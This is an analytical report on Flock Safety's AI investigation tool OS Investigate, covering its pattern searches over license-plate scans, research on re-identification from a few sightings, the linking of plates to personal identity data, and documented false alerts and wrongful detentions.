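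Flock, Axon and Motorola all offer records management systems, so any of them could hold a department's case files as well as its camera data. The ACLU's comparison of their products doesn't establish whether Axon or Motorola has anything like OS Investigate's pattern prompts. A department choosing between them should ask each company which records its AI can search, which other agencies' files are included, and whether company staff can read them.

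## Finding a vehicle without a plate or a name

Police usually search plate-reader records for a vehicle they already know about, such as one reported stolen or one whose plate number a witness wrote down. The officer types in the plate number and gets a list of the cameras that photographed it, with times. With one of OS Investigate's more conventional prompts, the officer can also ask for other vehicles near that plate, according to The Next Web, but still needs a reason to enter the first plate.

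In a pattern search, the officer supplies a place, a period and a behavior, and the software returns the plates of vehicles that fit. To do that, it has to compare the movements of everyone who drove through that place in that period. A search for the gray pickup's plate returns only the pickup's scans, but a search for the vehicles most often on the same street at night could return the pickup, a nurse's hatchback and the cars of half the residents.

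### Witnesses, shoppers and people on foot

The best-documented pattern search looks for witnesses. Engadget quotes the prompt as "find me witnesses based on vehicles most seen in," followed by blanks for a neighborhood, a period (14 days by default) and a time of day, but not for a crime.

A detective investigating a street robbery would presumably enter the hour of the robbery and get a list of vehicles that are regularly nearby at that hour. Because the list ranks vehicles by how regularly they appear, the one at the top may have been elsewhere that night, and one that passed only once, during the robbery, would be near the bottom or missing. If police know when the robbery happened, they can instead search for the vehicles that passed the nearest camera in those minutes. The list of regulars is more useful when nobody knows the time of the crime, or when a detective wants to talk to people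 who know the street well enough to have noticed a strange car.

Another prompt flags vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. The published accounts don't give its purpose, but theft rings that move from store to store are a likely target, since Flock has promoted other features for investigating organized retail crime. The same pattern fits people comparing prices, couriers who deliver groceries in their own cars, and many Christmas shoppers. The visits are also partly guesses, because a camera at the entrance to a shopping center shows that a car came in, but not which store the driver went to.

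WIRED also found that the tool could search for people inside an area drawn on a map, using only a physical description. Plate scans can't support this. TechRadar describes an existing interface that needs video cameras for open-ended searches. If OS Investigate also needs them to search for people, it would find little in a town that has only plate readers and a great deal in one with video cameras on its main streets. The kind of cameras a council buys would then determine how powerful the search is.

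According to reporters, the code also includes an instruction to leave out buses, semi-trucks, business vans and trailers. This makes practical sense, because a city bus passes the same cameras all day and would come first in any count of the most frequent vehicles. But the vehicles that remain are mostly private cars, SUVs and pickups, so the results are mainly about individuals and families.

The exclusion also treats people who drive for work unequally. It removes a plumber in a company van from the results but keeps a home health aide who visits the same patients in her own sedan. This is a particular drawback in a witness search, because a bus driver or parcel carrier who works the same street every day may be the person a detective should talk to.

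### Why a few sightings can single out a car

Thousands of cars may pass a busy camera in a morning, so a single sighting does little to identify one of them. Each further sighting removes most of the candidates, even if the places are ordinary, because hardly any cars share the same combination of places and times. Suppose 900 vehicles pass a camera near a school between eight and nine on Monday. Perhaps 60 of them also pass the hospital that evening, and two of those are near a church across town on Wednesday night. A fourth place and time will probably leave one car.

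The best-known measurement of this effect comes from *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013), which used 15 months of mobile phone data on 1.5 million people. Each record gave a person's location to the nearest phone antenna and the time to the nearest hour. Four of these records were enough to distinguish 95 percent of the people from everyone else in the data.

They then tested whether less precise data, with larger areas and longer periods, would hide people, but it helped surprisingly little. Uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would reduce the share of unique people by only about a fifth.

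Phone data usually follows one person, including into buildings and onto trains, wherever the network has coverage. Plate scans record a vehicle, which a family may share, and only where someone has installed a camera. But a scan is far more exact, because it places the vehicle at one camera at a precise time.

Gao, Sun and Cai (2019), in *Quantifying privacy vulnerability of individual mobility traces*, ran the same kind of test on actual plate-reader data. They had 260 million records of 14 million vehicles, collected by 516 roadside detectors in Guangzhou, China, in March 2017. To limit the computing needed, they drew a random sample of 100,000 vehicles. For each one, they picked a few of its records at random and counted how many vehicles in the sample had the same records. With five records, about 90 percent of the vehicles matched no other in the sample, even when the researchers reduced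 each record's time to the half of the day it fell in.

The sample's size makes that figure look stronger than it is. Gao and colleagues found that the number of matching vehicles grows roughly in proportion to the number of vehicles in the data, so a car that is unique among 100,000 may have several matches among 14 million. Critics of the phone studies had raised the same objection, and one estimated that only about 1 percent of people would be unique in a dataset of around 20 million.

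Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested the objection on three months of phone records from a million people. With three known points, the share of people who were unique fell only from 98 percent in a sample of 100,000 to 93 percent in the full million. With four points, their statistical model estimated the share at 93 percent in a population of 60 million. They also calculated a minimum that doesn't depend on the model, which was only 22 percent for four points but 87 percent for five. This minimum does assume that people move independently, which isn't true of couples or carpoolers.

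This answers the critics fairly well for phone records that are accurate to an hour. It doesn't support the Guangzhou figure for half-days, but that hardly matters for a police database, which has no reason to make its times less precise. Gao and colleagues noted that with times exact to the second, most vehicles in their data were already unique.

Two of their other results apply to Flock. Vehicles were much harder to single out from records of one continuous stretch of driving than from records scattered over the month, because many cars share a commute but few make all the same trips over a week. Vehicles were also about as easy to single out with two weeks of data as with four, since most people repeat their routes. The researchers tested this only on 12,431 vehicles with more than 1,000 records each that month, so it may not hold for people who seldom drive. Still, it suggests that Flock's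 shorter default retention period of seven days probably doesn't make the remaining scans much more anonymous, though it does remove a lot of history.

These researchers were worried about data published or shared after names or plates have been replaced with codes. Flock's records still contain the plates, but the studies are relevant to them too. If four or five places and times nearly always fit only one car, someone who knows where a person has been can use that knowledge in place of a plate number. As Gao and colleagues point out, being unique in the data is not the same as being identified, and connecting the plate to a person takes another record.

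The published prompts are much less specific than the tests in these studies. "Three or more shops in three days" doesn't specify which shops or what time, and in a large suburb it might fit thousands of cars. The research therefore doesn't show that OS Investigate's prompts pick out individuals, though it does show that an officer would need to add little detail before they did.

A car's movements can also reveal a lot about its driver. The ACLU of Rhode Island's *Letter* (2026) to the South Kingstown town council lists what location records can show, including where people worship, work and sleep, which doctors they see and where their children go to school. It takes repeated scans to show any of this, and the witness prompt counts those repeats.

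### How Flock's searches moved away from the plate

Flock let customers search for a vehicle without its plate number years before it built OS Investigate. The ACLU of Rhode Island contrasts Flock's cameras with the state's plate readers for tolls and traffic violations, which generally capture only the plate and serve one narrow purpose. Flock's customers can also search by features such as a pickup's roof rack. In a 2024 presentation that Schneier quotes, Flock called these details a "Vehicle Fingerprint" and told police they could "build stronger cases with less information upfront."

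The word "fingerprint" overstates how well these features identify a vehicle. A roof rack and a faded bumper sticker may distinguish one pickup from the others in a small town, but the manufacturer made thousands of the same model and an owner can peel off the sticker. Even so, the officer is searching for a particular vehicle that a witness saw, and lacks only its plate number.

Flock advertised a search for vehicles moving together and a "multi geo search" across several places. Schneier says this kind of analysis is older than AI. The National Security Agency used phone locations to find phones that were habitually near each other, as Edward Snowden revealed, and anyone with broad access to such data can do the same. Schneier is right about the method, but a spy agency having it is different from local police having it, and OS Investigate could make it available to a patrol officer who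 can type a sentence.

In February 2025 Flock announced Multi-State Insights, which alerts police when "suspect vehicles" appear in more than one state. In *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, a July 2025 ACLU article, Stanley called the feature a significant expansion of the camera network's purpose. He grouped it with "Convoy Search", which finds vehicles that cameras frequently record together, and a search for vehicles that have been in several locations. According to Kresak, OS Investigate now ranks a driver's "associates" by how often they appear at the same camera, which seems to build on the convoy search.

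Stanley argued that police had used the network to investigate existing suspicions and would now use it to generate new ones. He also pointed out that outsiders knew nothing about the algorithm's logic, training data or error rate. If Flock had trained it on past criminal cases, for example, it could have learned to treat driving in a heavily policed neighborhood as a sign of crime.

Flock's announcement was too vague to show whether Stanley was right about that feature. "Suspect vehicles" could mean cars that an algorithm flagged as suspicious, as he took it, or cars that police had already put on a list. If it meant cars already on a list, the feature would be an ordinary hot-list alert with a wider reach. The pattern prompts in OS Investigate are less ambiguous, because an officer can run them without naming a vehicle.

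Searches for people developed alongside searches for vehicles. Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* explains that an officer can type a description of a person and see possible matches from Flock's video cameras, instead of watching the footage as with an ordinary security camera. The searches that 404 Media reviewed included "heavy-set male with a black and white hat" and "person wearing orange vest and construction hat," which would fit many people on a building site. These searches usually covered a smaller area than plate searches, but some ran across many hundreds of cameras.

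The watch list that WIRED reported in September 2026 applies the same kind of search to future footage. An officer marks part of a city and enters a description, and the software monitors the video cameras there until someone who fits it appears. TechRadar gives the example "person wearing scrubs." Near a hospital, that description would produce an alert every few minutes. Unlike a search of old footage, a watch list keeps checking people after the officer sets it up, including people who were nowhere near the area at the time.

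### What the "loitering" searches were

For *Cops Are Using Flock to Spy on People*, an Intercept article from the same month, Biddle (2026) obtained search logs from the police department in Plano, Illinois. The logs recorded more than 1,200 searches under the category "Curfew/Loitering/Vagrancy Violations," but they are not further evidence of pattern searching. Other outlets picked up the story, and *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026), in Cybernews, misreported the 1,200 searches as 1,200 cameras.

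Officers choose the category from a menu when they search, and Flock's software hadn't detected anyone loitering. Many of the searches were for the plates of specific vehicles, although others were for people on foot. The logs cover only searches that reached Plano's cameras. The officers came from departments all over Illinois, from neighboring states and from a town in Georgia more than 600 miles away.

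The logs are still useful for judging OS Investigate because they show how little reason some officers need to search. Police in LaGrange, Georgia, searched more than 15,000 of Flock's camera systems over someone "lingering at a stop sign around midnight last night." On another occasion, they searched more than 6,000 networks because someone had walked out of a house that got many visitors. A search from Tennessee covered over 17,000 cameras, and the reason listed was a suspicious person at a planned protest site. Most of the loitering searches that Biddle reviewed had no case number.

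In each of these examples, an officer or someone who called the police had at least noticed a person, which a pattern search doesn't require. It is reasonable to expect that officers who search thousands of cameras over a driver at a stop sign will also try a prepared prompt that doesn't start from a particular driver.

Loitering laws have a related problem because they can describe almost anybody. Biddle recalls that in 1972 the Supreme Court struck down a Jacksonville, Florida, ordinance that covered "habitual loafers" and people strolling around without a lawful purpose. Matching a prompt is not a crime, but "visited three or more shops" is just as broad, and whoever uses it is just as free to decide which of the people it covers deserve attention.

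### A way to find witnesses, or a search with no suspect

Pattern searches are easiest to justify when a crime has left no leads. Suppose someone shoots a man on a residential street, nobody comes forward, and the police have no plate, description or name. Detectives have long returned to crime scenes at the same hour a day or a week later to ask passers-by what they saw. The witness prompt lets detectives do something similar from a desk, covering two weeks instead of one evening. It may also help them reach people who would never have answered a knock on the door.

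Drivers questioned by a detective at the roadside know that the police are asking questions, and can say they saw nothing and drive on, but people on the software's list don't know the list exists. Officers could learn a good deal about their routines before anyone speaks to them, and the same scans that identify someone as a possible witness can make that person look like a possible suspect within days.

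Flock's own examples are stronger than the prompts WIRED found, because they start with a crime. In the demonstration Perry describes, Langley looked for cars that tail armored trucks. Few people have an innocent reason to follow several armored trucks, so the pattern is rare and closely tied to the offense, while being on a certain street every evening is common and not closely tied to any offense.

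The people who commented for WIRED divided along these lines, although not by profession. Flock had told the public for years that its cameras "cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals," but Pichardo, the former officer, said he didn't see how anyone could now dispute that Flock "literally tracks people." The serving officer was uneasy about the tool but wanted police to have it. Buchodi expected that it would flag innocent activities and that investigators might find it useful, and he can easily be right about both. For example, a search that returns 40 cars would help a detective if one belonged to a witness, but it would also intrude on the other 39 drivers.

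Jay Stanley made the broadest objection when he told Kresak that the tool goes beyond helping police investigate suspicious people and is now "deciding who is suspicious." His description is most accurate when an officer asks an open question, such as Marlow's "Find me criminal patterns," because the model then has to determine what counts as suspicious. It is less accurate for the shops search, where a person has decided that three shops in three days is worth a look and the software only finds the matching cars. It is also less accurate for the witness search, where nobody is a suspect, at least at first.

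But the person who decided on three shops probably works for Flock. An officer who uses a prepared prompt adopts the company's judgment about what criminal behavior looks like, perhaps without noticing that it is a judgment. Stanley asked in 2025 whether anyone knows of movement patterns that are typical of criminals and wouldn't also match far more innocent people. Flock hasn't published an answer, and only tests on real cases can establish how often such matches are wrong.

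According to Perry, Langley told police chiefs that agencies can share effective prompts and workflows. A pattern that detectives in one city wrote for a particular gang of thieves could then become a routine search in a town where the gang has never been and nobody knows why the detectives chose the number three.

Some critics worry more about later governments than about today's police. Alex Marthews, who chairs the civil liberties group Restore The Fourth, reminded Kresak of Calvary Chapel San Jose, a California church that held indoor services in defiance of COVID rules. The government later used phone-location data to monitor who was there. The worshipers hadn't expected anyone to use that technology against them, and Marthews thinks the same could happen with Flock's tools. The example involves phones and a public health order, but like a pattern search, it starts with a place, a period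 and a behavior rather than a name.

The results of a pattern search may also stay in use after the search ends. Perry reports that the version Langley demonstrated could automatically build hot lists. It is unclear from the published accounts whether an officer can add the results of a pattern search directly to one. A buyer should ask, because if so, a car that once fitted a loose description could set off an alert at every camera it passes.

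## From a vehicle to a named person

A pattern search returns plate numbers, and police then have to find out who was driving. After a shooting in Providence, Rhode Island, in December 2025, investigators had only a tip about a gray Nissan with Florida plates, with no name or plate number. Fortune (2026) reports that they searched 30 days of records from more than 70 Flock cameras and found that the car had passed 14 times since December 1. The records gave them the full plate number, which led them to a rental car. Less than a week after the shooting, they traced a man to a storage unit in New Hampshire.

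The cameras supplied the plate, but the man's name had to come from another source, presumably the rental company. According to 404 Media, an officer ordinarily takes a plate from the scans, finds the owner in another source such as motor vehicle records, and then searches public records for an address and other details. OS Investigate can combine these steps, so an officer who asks about a vehicle may get a person's name in the same answer.

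### What a name adds to a plate

Suppose the gray pickup belongs to a retired teacher. Without a name, the scans show that a pickup was on Elm Street at 2:14 on Tuesday morning and near a cancer clinic on Thursday. When the software adds her name, both scans become part of her history, along with all the older scans of the truck still in the database, recorded when police had no interest in her. An officer can also start with her name, find her plate and look up where the truck has been.

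The owner's grandson may have been driving the car when it was scanned on Tuesday, but a screen that shows her name beside the scan makes that easy to forget.

The code that WIRED examined links a plate to much more than the owner's name. OS Investigate can attach addresses, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts, according to The Next Web. Engadget says a search for a witness could also turn up the witness's friends. Relatives and friends who have never driven past a camera could appear in the results only because they know someone who has. It isn't clear from these reports whether "online accounts" means only usernames or also what people have posted.

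Some criticism of Flock also mentions Social Security numbers, but The Next Web, Engadget and Gizmodo don't list them among OS Investigate's results. The claim comes from a separate analysis of Nova, Flock's data platform, which said officers could search by Social Security number. Since OS Investigate reportedly runs its searches through Nova, it is fair to ask Flock about the numbers, but the tool is not known to display them.

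### Where the identity data come from

Flock was planning this step by May 2025. In meeting audio that 404 Media obtained, an employee said Nova would let police "jump from LPR to person" and then to other people connected by marriage or gang affiliation. The employee described three outside sources: data breaches, commercial data, and public records such as marriage licenses, property records and campaign finance reports.

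The employee named two credit bureaus, Equifax and TransUnion, as sources of commercial data. Both receive personal information when someone opens a credit card, and some credit bureaus repackage such information and sell it to police or data brokers. 404 Media reports that TransUnion's TLOxp product can include addresses, social media data and vehicle ownership. Vehicle ownership is especially useful here because it can link a plate to a person without a query to the state's motor vehicle department. The recording shows that Flock discussed these sources, but not that either company supplies it. TransUnion would not comment on its business relationships, and Equifax did not respond.

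Flock's later list of what Nova would supply included public records, open-source intelligence and plate-reader data, but not commercial identity data. The code for OS Investigate, however, refers to commercial identity databases. The two may be consistent, since Flock says customers choose their data inputs and a department may have its own subscription. Flock may also count a data broker's compilation as "public records information," or it may have changed its plans in the 15 months between the two reports. The contracts and invoices should show which company sells the data and who pays for it.

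"Open-source intelligence" is just as hard to define. Beryl Lipton, a researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told 404 Media that police now stretch the term to cover hacked information that companies collect from the internet and resell. A council would find a list of named sources much more useful than the term.

Identity data can help police even without plate scans. Flock Safety's *How Porterville PD Transformed Digital Investigations with Flock Nova OSINT* (2025) describes a California police department that received tips about online crimes against children. Fewer than one in ten belonged to the city, and many of the others seemed to come from Porterville only because the internet provider had an office there. Checking a tip could take two days. The department's crime analyst, Melinda Rios, cut that to 20 or 30 minutes by using Nova to research internet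 addresses and other digital identifiers.

Those figures come from Flock's marketing, but the explanation is plausible. Much of the benefit came from ruling cases out. Rios did this before the department had fully connected Nova to its own systems. Police also used Nova to identify people associated with registered firearms before tactical operations. None of these uses requires a history of anyone's driving, so a department that wants them doesn't have to accept the connection to plate scans.

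In December 2025, San Diego police signed up for a free one-year trial of Nova, which would have cost $230,000 a year afterward, according to a contract that Axios obtained. The trial included open-source intelligence and data from other police agencies. Lieutenant Kristopher McAndrew said that Nova would not have pulled in plate-reader data and that the department never activated it.

McAndrew also said the trial was exempt from the city's surveillance review because Nova analyzes data from technology the city had already approved. That argument is weak when applied to open-source intelligence, which doesn't come from the city's own devices. The city's privacy board learned of the contract only when Axios showed it to them.

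### The "workup" on people with several arrests

One of the prewritten prompts starts with people instead of vehicles. According to The Next Web, it directs the tool to find everyone arrested more than twice in two years, map their homes and produce a detailed "workup" on three of them.

The prompt, as The Next Web describes it, doesn't specify a new crime or a type of offense. Unless the officer adds them, three arrests for sleeping in a park count the same as three for burglary. A detective could have a good reason to run a similar search. If burglars have broken into eight houses in a month, checking on people who live nearby and have recent burglary arrests is ordinary police work.

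The Next Web doesn't describe what a workup contains. If a workup draws on everything else the tool can reportedly reach, it could cover the relatives, phone numbers, online accounts, vehicles and recent movements of someone whom police don't suspect of anything new.

If 200 people in a city fit the description, the officer might narrow the list to three, or the software might select the three with the most arrests. If the language model selects them without a fixed rule, the department may be unable to tell one of the three why it investigated her and not the other 197.

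### Cars that pass the same cameras

Kresak reports that OS Investigate also ranks a driver's "associates" by how often their vehicles appear at the same camera. The ACLU said Flock's earlier convoy search already put the company "squarely in the business of tracking people's associations." Identity data can link the listed vehicles to named people.

Suppose the software counts two cars as together when they pass a camera within two minutes of each other. It would then connect a getaway car with a second car carrying the stolen goods, which would help if police have identified only the first. But it would also connect two strangers who leave the same street at the same time every morning and take the same road to work. After two weeks, the commuters could have far more shared sightings than two burglars who drove together once, and so rank higher. How often strangers match by chance depends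 on traffic and where the cameras are.

"Associate" is a poor word for this because police usually use it to mean someone with a known connection to a suspect, while the software has found only that two vehicles were near each other. As The Next Web points out, the owners may never have met.

Other links in a joined system rest on quite different evidence. A marriage license shows that two people married, although they may since have divorced. A gang affiliation in a police file may be one officer's opinion from years ago. If the screen lists a wife, a supposed gang member and a fellow commuter all as connections, the detective needs to see the basis for each one before using it.

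Even an accurate ranking would be dangerous if an officer misused it. Around the time of the Providence search, a Florida officer was using Flock to watch for his estranged wife, according to Fortune. With OS Investigate, an officer like him could also find out whose car often travels with his wife's.

### The dispute over stolen data

The part of the leaked audio that caused Flock the most trouble was about ParkMobile, an app that lets drivers pay for parking by phone. In 2021, hackers stole ParkMobile records containing license plate numbers along with email addresses, phone numbers and, in some cases, mailing addresses. Nova could use such records to link a plate to a person, and the employee in the recording said that "Nova ingests that."

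Some of the employee's colleagues objected. One wrote in the company's internal Slack chat, "I was pretty horrified to hear we use stolen data in our system." The colleague worried that buying such data would encourage more theft, and asked whether data stolen from Flock should then become standard in everyone else's products.

On May 30, 2025, Flock Safety announced that "Nova will not supply any data purchased from known data breaches or stolen ..." The company accused 404 Media's first article of relying on "rumors, early product discussions" and private meetings. But it acknowledged that some agencies testing Nova were already using data from breaches, which they had obtained themselves.

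According to 404 Media's *Flock Decides Not to Use Hacked Data in People Search Tool*, an executive told staff the same day that Flock had explored using hacked data "because investigators told us they wanted to do it," especially for crimes such as child exploitation and human trafficking. The executive said Flock had rejected the idea after an internal review, and that the earlier discussions had been about what Nova could do, not necessarily what Flock would implement.

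This confirms the main point of 404 Media's story, that Flock was seriously considering using stolen data. It is still unclear whether Nova ever used the ParkMobile records, because two employees talked as if it was already using them, but the executive described this only as a possibility.

In December 2025 a researcher named Joshua reopened the dispute with an analysis on the site NexaNet.ai, which van Pelt quotes in *License Plate Reader Company Flock Said It Does Not Use Dark Web*. Joshua found that Nova's browser code "defines, fetches, stores, and displays" a data source named Dark Data. The code had what he called selectors, or kinds of identifier to search by: Social Security numbers, credit card numbers, cryptocurrency wallets, internet addresses and usernames.

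An anonymous set of answers for city councils, *What Flock Safety Won't Tell You* (2026), adds that the code included a setting for whether a user had access to this data and that results had a field called "leak name." Both accounts come from critics of Flock who were describing someone else's work, though the second includes the caveat that Flock could have disabled the feature on its servers.

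If the descriptions are accurate, someone built a search screen for leaked personal data. Its field for the name of a leak doesn't fit the way some businesses use "dark data", to mean records they own and never analyze. But as with the code for OS Investigate, the screen doesn't prove that there was any data behind it.

The code doesn't show who supplied the data either, and Flock's promise covered only what Flock itself would supply. A department could buy breached data from another company and search it through Nova. Both the analysis and Flock's statement could then be correct, even though police could still use Nova to find someone's stolen phone number.

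It is also possible that programmers wrote the screen before May 30 and never removed it. Flock could show this with the code's revision history. If programmers were still improving the screen in the autumn, the company would have much more to explain.

A department can protect itself without settling that dispute. It can sign a contract that bans breached data from every source, including the department's own subscriptions, and ask Flock to show that no user account has access to the feature. The answer matters particularly to defense lawyers because, as 404 Media notes, using hacked data in a criminal case would raise questions about who had handled it before the police did.

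### "Cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals"

Flock and its customers have assured the public in several ways that its system is about vehicles and not people. In 2024 the City of Bloomington, Illinois, told residents that Flock "will never record names, phone numbers, or addresses." In *Safety Is a Fundamental Right*, still online in November 2026, Flock answers a question about facial recognition by saying, "Flock cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals." On a second page with the same title, the company makes the narrower claim that its plate readers do not identify drivers or passengers.

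The narrower claim is sound, because a plate reader produces the same scan of the pickup whether or not the department has bought software that can find the teacher's name. Testing the camera alone would therefore never reveal a problem. The software identifies the teacher later, by matching the plate with a record that someone else created for another purpose.

The broader claim is about "Flock," which also sells the software that does the matching. That software attaches a name, an address and relatives to a plate, so it is clearly intended to help police identify individuals. It may still be true that Flock cannot "recognize" people, if that means by their faces. Even the video watch list that TechRadar describes looks for anyone who fits a description, without identifying them.

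The word "track" is more debatable. Flock Safety's *Is Flock Mass Surveillance?* (2026) argues that plate readers "do not and cannot track vehicles, much less individual people," because each one photographs the rear of a vehicle at a single moment. Each camera covers only 40 to 70 feet of road. Flock also cites an analysis in which its cameras captured a vehicle in only a fraction of the 30-minute periods examined, and says nobody ever looks at most of the images.

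These are good reasons to doubt that police can follow every car everywhere. But police don't need a continuous record to follow someone, and 14 sightings of the Nissan were enough to help them in Providence. Flock itself uses the word "track" when selling to police. Its FlockOS page quotes a major from the police department in Dunwoody, Georgia, who says officers saw vehicles enter through the plate readers and "tracked them across the city." FlockOS combines those readers with other sources, so the major's statement and Flock's claim about a single camera can both be true.

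The page with the narrower claim also says that plate readers don't assign risk scores or guess who might commit a crime. This is also true of the cameras. The workup prompt doesn't necessarily produce a score, but it does select people for attention because of past arrests. A resident who had read Flock's assurance would probably be surprised that the company wrote such a prompt.

According to Gizmodo, Flock replied that OS Investigate is "a separate product." That answer is reasonable for a town that has bought only cameras and does not share its scans, since its officers would still have to look up each vehicle's owner by other means.

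That answer is less satisfactory if the town shares its scans. A department in the next county could use OS Investigate to attach names to vehicles that the town's cameras photographed, even though the town never bought the tool and may have told residents that the system doesn't identify anyone. Before repeating that assurance, the town should find out which agencies can search its scans and what other records those agencies can join to them.

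## How reliable and how useful the results are

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an evaluation of OS Investigate. But it relies on plate scans and police records, which officers have used for years, and there is evidence about how those go wrong and how much they help.

### Misread plates

Flock has given different accuracy figures for its plate readers, ranging from 93 to 99 percent, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) uses the lower figure and concludes that well over a billion of the 20 billion readings each month are wrong. That may be too high, because the 93 percent is the share of passing plates that the cameras capture accurately, and the other 7 percent could include plates they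 failed to read at all.

Alerts in Roseville, California, are better evidence because people checked them. The Roseville Police Department found that the cameras had misread the plate in 1,011 of 1,427 alerts (71 percent) for stolen vehicles or vehicles linked to felonies.

A camera network can read 99 percent of plates correctly and still produce mostly false alerts, because wanted vehicles are rare. Suppose ten wanted vehicles pass in a month, along with a million ordinary cars. If the cameras misread 25 of the ordinary plates as numbers on the hot list, 25 of the 35 alerts are wrong, which is also 71 percent. The same car can cause several false alerts. TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong 71%* reports that cameras in Roseville read a 9 on one driver's plate as an 8 at least six times.

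Flock blamed Roseville's unusual setup, in which the cameras photograph vehicles only from behind to avoid recording drivers' faces. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Flock's public defense of its plate readers, in which the company says they photograph the rear of a vehicle.

None of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. In Roseville, a dispatcher compares the photograph with the wanted plate and calls the agency that listed it. An officer then has to read the plate on the car and repeat it to the dispatcher. In Toledo, Ohio, in April 2024, a camera read a 7 as a 2, and officers held an innocent driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours.

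Roseville police point out that the 71 percent applies only to automatic alerts, not to searches officers run themselves, but the department gives no error rate for those searches. An officer can easily catch a misread plate by looking at the photograph, but has less reason to look when the scan is one of hundreds behind a ranked list. Misreadings can also hide a vehicle. According to Jalopnik, Roseville's cameras failed to flag some wanted vehicles that drove past. In a pattern search, a few missed scans could remove the offender from the results without any indication on the screen.

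### Outdated and incomplete records

A camera can read a plate correctly and still trigger a false alert if the police record is wrong. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined alerts in Los Angeles police cars in August and September 2025. For 161 alerts, officers confirmed that the plate matched but then found that the vehicle wasn't stolen. Another 337 alerts led to the recovery of a stolen vehicle. Nearly a third of these 498 alerts were therefore false.

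404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that in many cases a plate had stayed on the hot list after the owner got the car back, so officers were sometimes investigating the lawful owner. The police department blamed delays by other jurisdictions or by owners. 404 Media says police pulled over all 161 people, but the inspector general's summary doesn't state this. The inspector general also found that the department doesn't fully or accurately document what officers do after an alert.

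Oak Park, Illinois, is the only place the Institute for Justice found that regularly publishes reports on such errors. In a typical period there, police released the driver because of data problems in a third or more of the traffic stops that followed a Flock alert. The Los Angeles and Oak Park figures measure different things, but both suggest that bad records are a common cause of false alerts, even when the camera works.

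An entry can also be incomplete. In 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, tracked a car journalist for days and then detained him and his wife over the Range Rover he was testing. According to the account in Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, the stolen plate was 34 03 DTM and the journalist's was 34 10 DTM. Police had entered the stolen plate as "34 DTM", and Flock's software didn't register the small digits in the middle of his plate.

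A Flock representative later said the system would have flagged the car even if it had read those digits. According to Schneier, the representative explained that officers want alerts on partial matches because they sometimes have only a few characters of a plate. Such alerts are reasonable if officers know the system sends them and compare the full plate before acting. But in a system that joins plate scans and police records, the same loose matching could bring up someone else's case file.

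Calling the agency that made an entry will usually show whether it is current. Police also tend to discover a false hot-list alert, because they stop the car and find the owner in it. But an old arrest record that only moves someone up a list may never have an effect visible enough to lead anyone to correct it.

### Two cars or two people treated as one

In November 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking. They had no plate number, so they used Flock's search by vehicle features, which found a different red Alfa Romeo. It had been five miles away at the time of the crime. Police arrested all three people in it, and one spent nearly a month in jail. In Volusia County, Florida, a woman spent 13 days in jail because she drove a black Dodge Durango like one that police suspected was involved in a fatal hit-and-run.

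Software can also mistakenly merge two people's records. In Redmond, Washington, in August 2025, officers detained an innocent man after data in Flock's system wrongly linked him to his son's vehicle. A tool that joins more sources has more chances to make this mistake, since fathers and sons may share a name, an address and a car.

These errors often leave contradictions. A merged record may contain two dates of birth, or two scans too far apart for a car to have covered the distance in the time between them. An officer can notice the contradiction if the screen shows the original records, but a tidy profile may leave out the conflicting detail.

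### An illustration: one burglar among 50,000 vehicles

A pattern search can return the wrong person even if every plate and record is correct. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50,000 vehicles use a city's roads and one belongs to a burglar. A pattern has an 80 percent chance of fitting the burglar's vehicle and fits only 0.5 percent of the others.

A false match rate of 0.5 percent among 50,000 vehicles produces 250 matches to vehicles unconnected to the burglary. On average, the results also include 0.8 vehicles belonging to the burglar, so the chance that a given match is the burglar's is 0.8 in 250.8, or about 0.3 percent.

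The detective then keeps only the vehicles whose owners have an arrest record. Suppose half of burglars have one. How much this filter helps depends almost entirely on how many of the 250 innocent owners also have an arrest record.

| Search | Innocent vehicles left | Chance that the burglar's vehicle is still included | Chance that a given match is the burglar's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern only | 250 | 80% | about 0.3% |
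| Pattern and arrest record, which 1% of the innocent owners have | 2.5 | 40% | about 14% |
| Pattern and arrest record, which 10% of the innocent owners have | 25 | 40% | about 1.6% |

The 10 percent figure could apply if the pattern and the arrests both come from neighborhoods that police watch closely. More cameras there would produce more scans, so innocent residents would fit more patterns. More patrols would lead to more arrests, including arrests for minor offenses. *Surveillance Inequality* (Keener, Finn and Baird, 2026) found that predominantly Black and high-poverty neighborhoods in Hampton Roads, Virginia, had a disproportionate share of the plate readers. In a closely watched neighborhood, the pattern and an arrest record both partly reflect where the person lives, so the record adds less new information.

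Joining sources therefore helps only as far as their errors are independent. When software copies a 911 caller's mistake into the case report, the two records agree, but both come from the same witness. An officer who sees a pattern match and an arrest record on screen can't tell whether the chance is 14 percent or 1.6 percent. A department could find out by checking how many of all the matches have arrest records before looking closely at any one.

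Even in the best case in the table, the driver of a matching car is six times as likely to be innocent as guilty. The results can still be useful, because a detective can check the three matching cars in an afternoon. But a match would be a poor reason to arrest any of the three drivers, and there is a 60 percent chance that the burglar isn't among them.

Chance also affects the ranking of a driver's "associates". If 600 vehicles an hour pass a camera, about 40 others will pass within two minutes before or after the gray pickup. Most will be different cars each day, but commuters repeat their trips. Suppose 300 of them pass every weekday, each at a random moment in the half hour around the pickup's usual time. In two working weeks, about ten of them would pass within two minutes of it on four or more days by chance. A better ranking would compare the number of shared sightings with the number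 expected by chance, and give more weight to sightings on quiet roads or at unusual hours.

### Answers that misstate the records

After the searches finish, a language model summarizes the results. It can call a witness a suspect, combine two reports about different men, or add a detail that is in none of the records (a "hallucination"). Alex Marthews of Restore The Fourth told Kresak that this could lead police to arrest innocent people. Nobody appears to have published how often it happens when a model summarizes police files.

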